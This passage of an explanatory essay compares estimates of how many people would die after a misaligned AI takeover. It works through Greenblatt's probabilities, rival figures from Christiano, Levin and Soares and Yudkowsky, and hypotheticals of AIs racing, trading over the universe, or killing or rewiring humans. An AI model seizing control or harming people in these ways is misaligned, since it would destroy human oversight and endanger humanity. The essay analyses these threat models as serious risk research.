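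The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together. Without an agreement, one AI that didn't care about people could force the rest to match its pace. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expected AIs to divide the universe by trading with each other, but thought they might leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else. If the AIs did negotiate, one that cared about people might be enough to save humanity, because the others would give up almost nothing by agreeing.

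Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could easily gain a decisive lead. Such a lead would remove the danger from races, but humanity's survival would then depend on that AI's motives.

### How impatient is too impatient?

A lone AI might also be unwilling to wait. Greenblatt says a small motive to preserve humanity could fail if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it valued. Very little impatience would be enough to cause a loss of about that size. An AI that valued each year 0.0012 percent less than the year before would lose a millionth in a month, although it would still care about events tens of thousands of years away.

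Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. By the time an impatient AI had taken over, much of what it wanted would have lost its value, so it would have less reason to try and more reason to accept a deal from humans. This is convincing for an AI that wants results within weeks. But an AI that valued each year 5 percent less than the last would still keep more than three-quarters of the value of winning after a five-year takeover. It would have almost as much reason to take over as a patient AI, yet it would lose about 0.4 percent of that value from a month's delay, which is four million times a billionth. Greenblatt's reply therefore does little to address moderate impatience.

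### When the AI wants something else from people

An AI might kill people because of a preference it has about humans. Christiano suggested that it might dislike them. Greenblatt thinks such preferences are unlikely, but possible because humans feature so heavily in an AI's training. He also counts some changes to people as death, such as rewiring their brains without their informed consent so that they approve of the AI. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on Redwood Research's website expected most failures of this kind to produce crude simulations of humans that praise the AI's work around the clock.

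Greenblatt doubts that such preferences would last, mainly because an AI would probably settle, on reflection, on caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. The same argument counts against a lasting wish to keep those people alive. It is weaker against a general respect for what existing beings want, which is the kind of caring Greenblatt finds most natural.

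Even concern for others can lead to violence. One commenter imagined a planet of conscious beings who believe they are morally obliged to build a machine that will turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. They would not accept paperclips made elsewhere instead. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of future humans would demand violent intervention. An AI might see some human customs the same way. It could end those customs without killing anyone, but it might change people so much that Greenblatt would count them as dead.

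### Adding up Greenblatt's guesses

Every probability in this debate is a personal judgment, because nobody has observed a takeover and no tested model produces these figures. Christiano asked readers to treat his own probabilities as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. The arithmetic still helps show which assumptions matter.

Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over. He puts the chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive fails at about 20 percent. The chance that the motive exists and succeeds is then 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 percent, which he rounds to 70 percent. He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motive, which would overcome many of the obstacles. Including that possibility lowers the overall chance of failure to about 15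 percent and raises the chance of success to 72 percent. The possibility that AIs don't want to expand quickly raises it a little further.

This leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The 15 percent matches the chance that the AI has no motive at all to preserve people. He does not explain the split, but it would make sense if an AI with such a motive usually saved some people even when the motive failed to prevent mass deaths.

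| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Active preferences about humans | 4% | About 7% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| All three | About 25% | About 50% |

Greenblatt gives every figure except the 7 percent, which comes from his 8 percent chance of many deaths. Half of that 8 percent is extinction, and the calculation assumes that about 70 percent of people die in the other half. The takeover figures apply only if expansion doesn't cause extinction.

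The three extinction risks add up to 24 percent, or about 22 percent if they are independent, because they then sometimes coincide. Greenblatt rounds to 25 percent. He then estimates that 35 percent of people die in the other 75 percent of cases:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

The table gives the same answer. A person has to survive all three dangers, and the chance of doing so is 0.70 × 0.93 × 0.75, or about 0.49.

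In the second calculation, if keeping people alive required nothing from the AI and industrial expansion killed nobody, the chance of survival would be 0.93 × 0.75, or about 70 percent. On Greenblatt's figures, about 30 percent of people would still die, mostly during the takeover.

### The later figures for care and trade

In the comments, Greenblatt later split the small motive into two parts. He gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough in themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would make it worth their while to spend that much. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

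1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.75) = 0.84

which is almost exactly his original 85 percent. But the 75 percent has two conditions attached. The AIs must care about acausal trade, and nobody else must be paying them more for some other outcome. If both conditions held half the time, the figure for trade would fall to 37.5 percent and the combined figure to 59 percent. With the rest of his arithmetic unchanged, expansion would then kill a large fraction of humanity about half the time.

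The two parts are not independent either. Greenblatt agreed that if humans would not, on reflection, care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence against both. If the two parts overlapped completely, their combined chance would be no higher than the larger of the two figures.

Greenblatt himself became somewhat more pessimistic, raising the chance that rapid expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something equally bad to them, to perhaps 35 percent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25 percent, but it is unclear whether that covers expansion alone. If it does, adding the other two causes gives about 32 percent. In 2023 he first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at one in three, then lowered the chance that more than 99 percent of people would die to 20 percent. His estimates have moved by more than ten percentage points in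 both directions without any decisive new evidence.

### Why other estimates differ

The table compares estimates that all assume a takeover.

| Who | Extinction or close to it | Average share of people killed | Premise that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% | About 50% | Concern or trade would give the AI a small motive |
| Christiano | No separate figure | About 50% | AIs might fight each other |
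| Levin | 78% | 89% | An AI would exterminate people who resisted |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Nearly certain | Nearly everyone | Any slight concern would be for the wrong thing |

In 2023, Christiano gave an AI takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people. Elsewhere that year he put the chance of takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of it at 11%, which is again half. He reached nearly the same total as Greenblatt for different reasons. He thought races, weak AIs and unusual preferences were each more likely to kill people than complete indifference. Proof that AIs would be slightly kind would therefore change his estimate less than proof that they would cooperate with one another.

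Levin thinks either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. He expects people to fight back if an AI's industry threatens to boil the oceans, and either to defeat the AI early or to force it to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

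The comparison with airline passengers is weak because they share one aircraft, whereas people are spread over a planet. California's Indian population, for example, fell by four-fifths between 1846 and 1873 without disappearing. Levin argues more convincingly that a superintelligence could soon have far more destructive power than it needed to kill everyone, so half of humanity would survive only if something held the AI back. Greenblatt thinks a small motive might be enough to hold it back.

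Levin's 89 percent also depends on what he counts as a takeover. Overall, he gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If half of humanity dies in the middle case, the average death toll is 33 percent of humanity. Dividing that by 37 percent, the combined chance of the first two outcomes, gives 89 percent, so he seems to assume that a takeover always kills more than 1 percent of people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost no one, his 89 percent would fall to 70 percent.

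Greenblatt and the MIRI authors disagree partly because they define death differently. Soares said that every plausible future he saw for humanity after such a takeover involved something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. He includes an AI storing people's brains and selling them to aliens. Greenblatt counts some uploads as survivors, but he says that counting all uploads made without consent as deaths would not change his numbers much, so most of the disagreement must be about the AI's motives.

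The estimated risk depends heavily on how likely an AI is to care even a little about people. The reader on Redwood's website accepted the basic argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He attributed about 1 percent to values from training, 1 percent to bargains with humans in other branches of the world, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens. If we replace Greenblatt's 85 percent with 12 percent and keep Greenblatt's other figures, the AI has a strong enough motive to spare people only about 10 percent of the time. Industrial expansion then kills most people in about nine takeovers out of ten, close to what Soares and Yudkowsky expect.

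Public estimates of the risk that AI kills everyone usually don't assume a takeover. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He was speaking of the next ten years and considers current risks low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026).

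If takeover is the only route to extinction, a 10 percent chance of extinction implies a 40 percent chance of takeover on Greenblatt's figures, but only slightly more than 10 percent on Soares and Yudkowsky's. Two people can therefore give the same chance of extinction while disagreeing sharply about whether an AI that took over would spare anyone. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who puts the danger at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".
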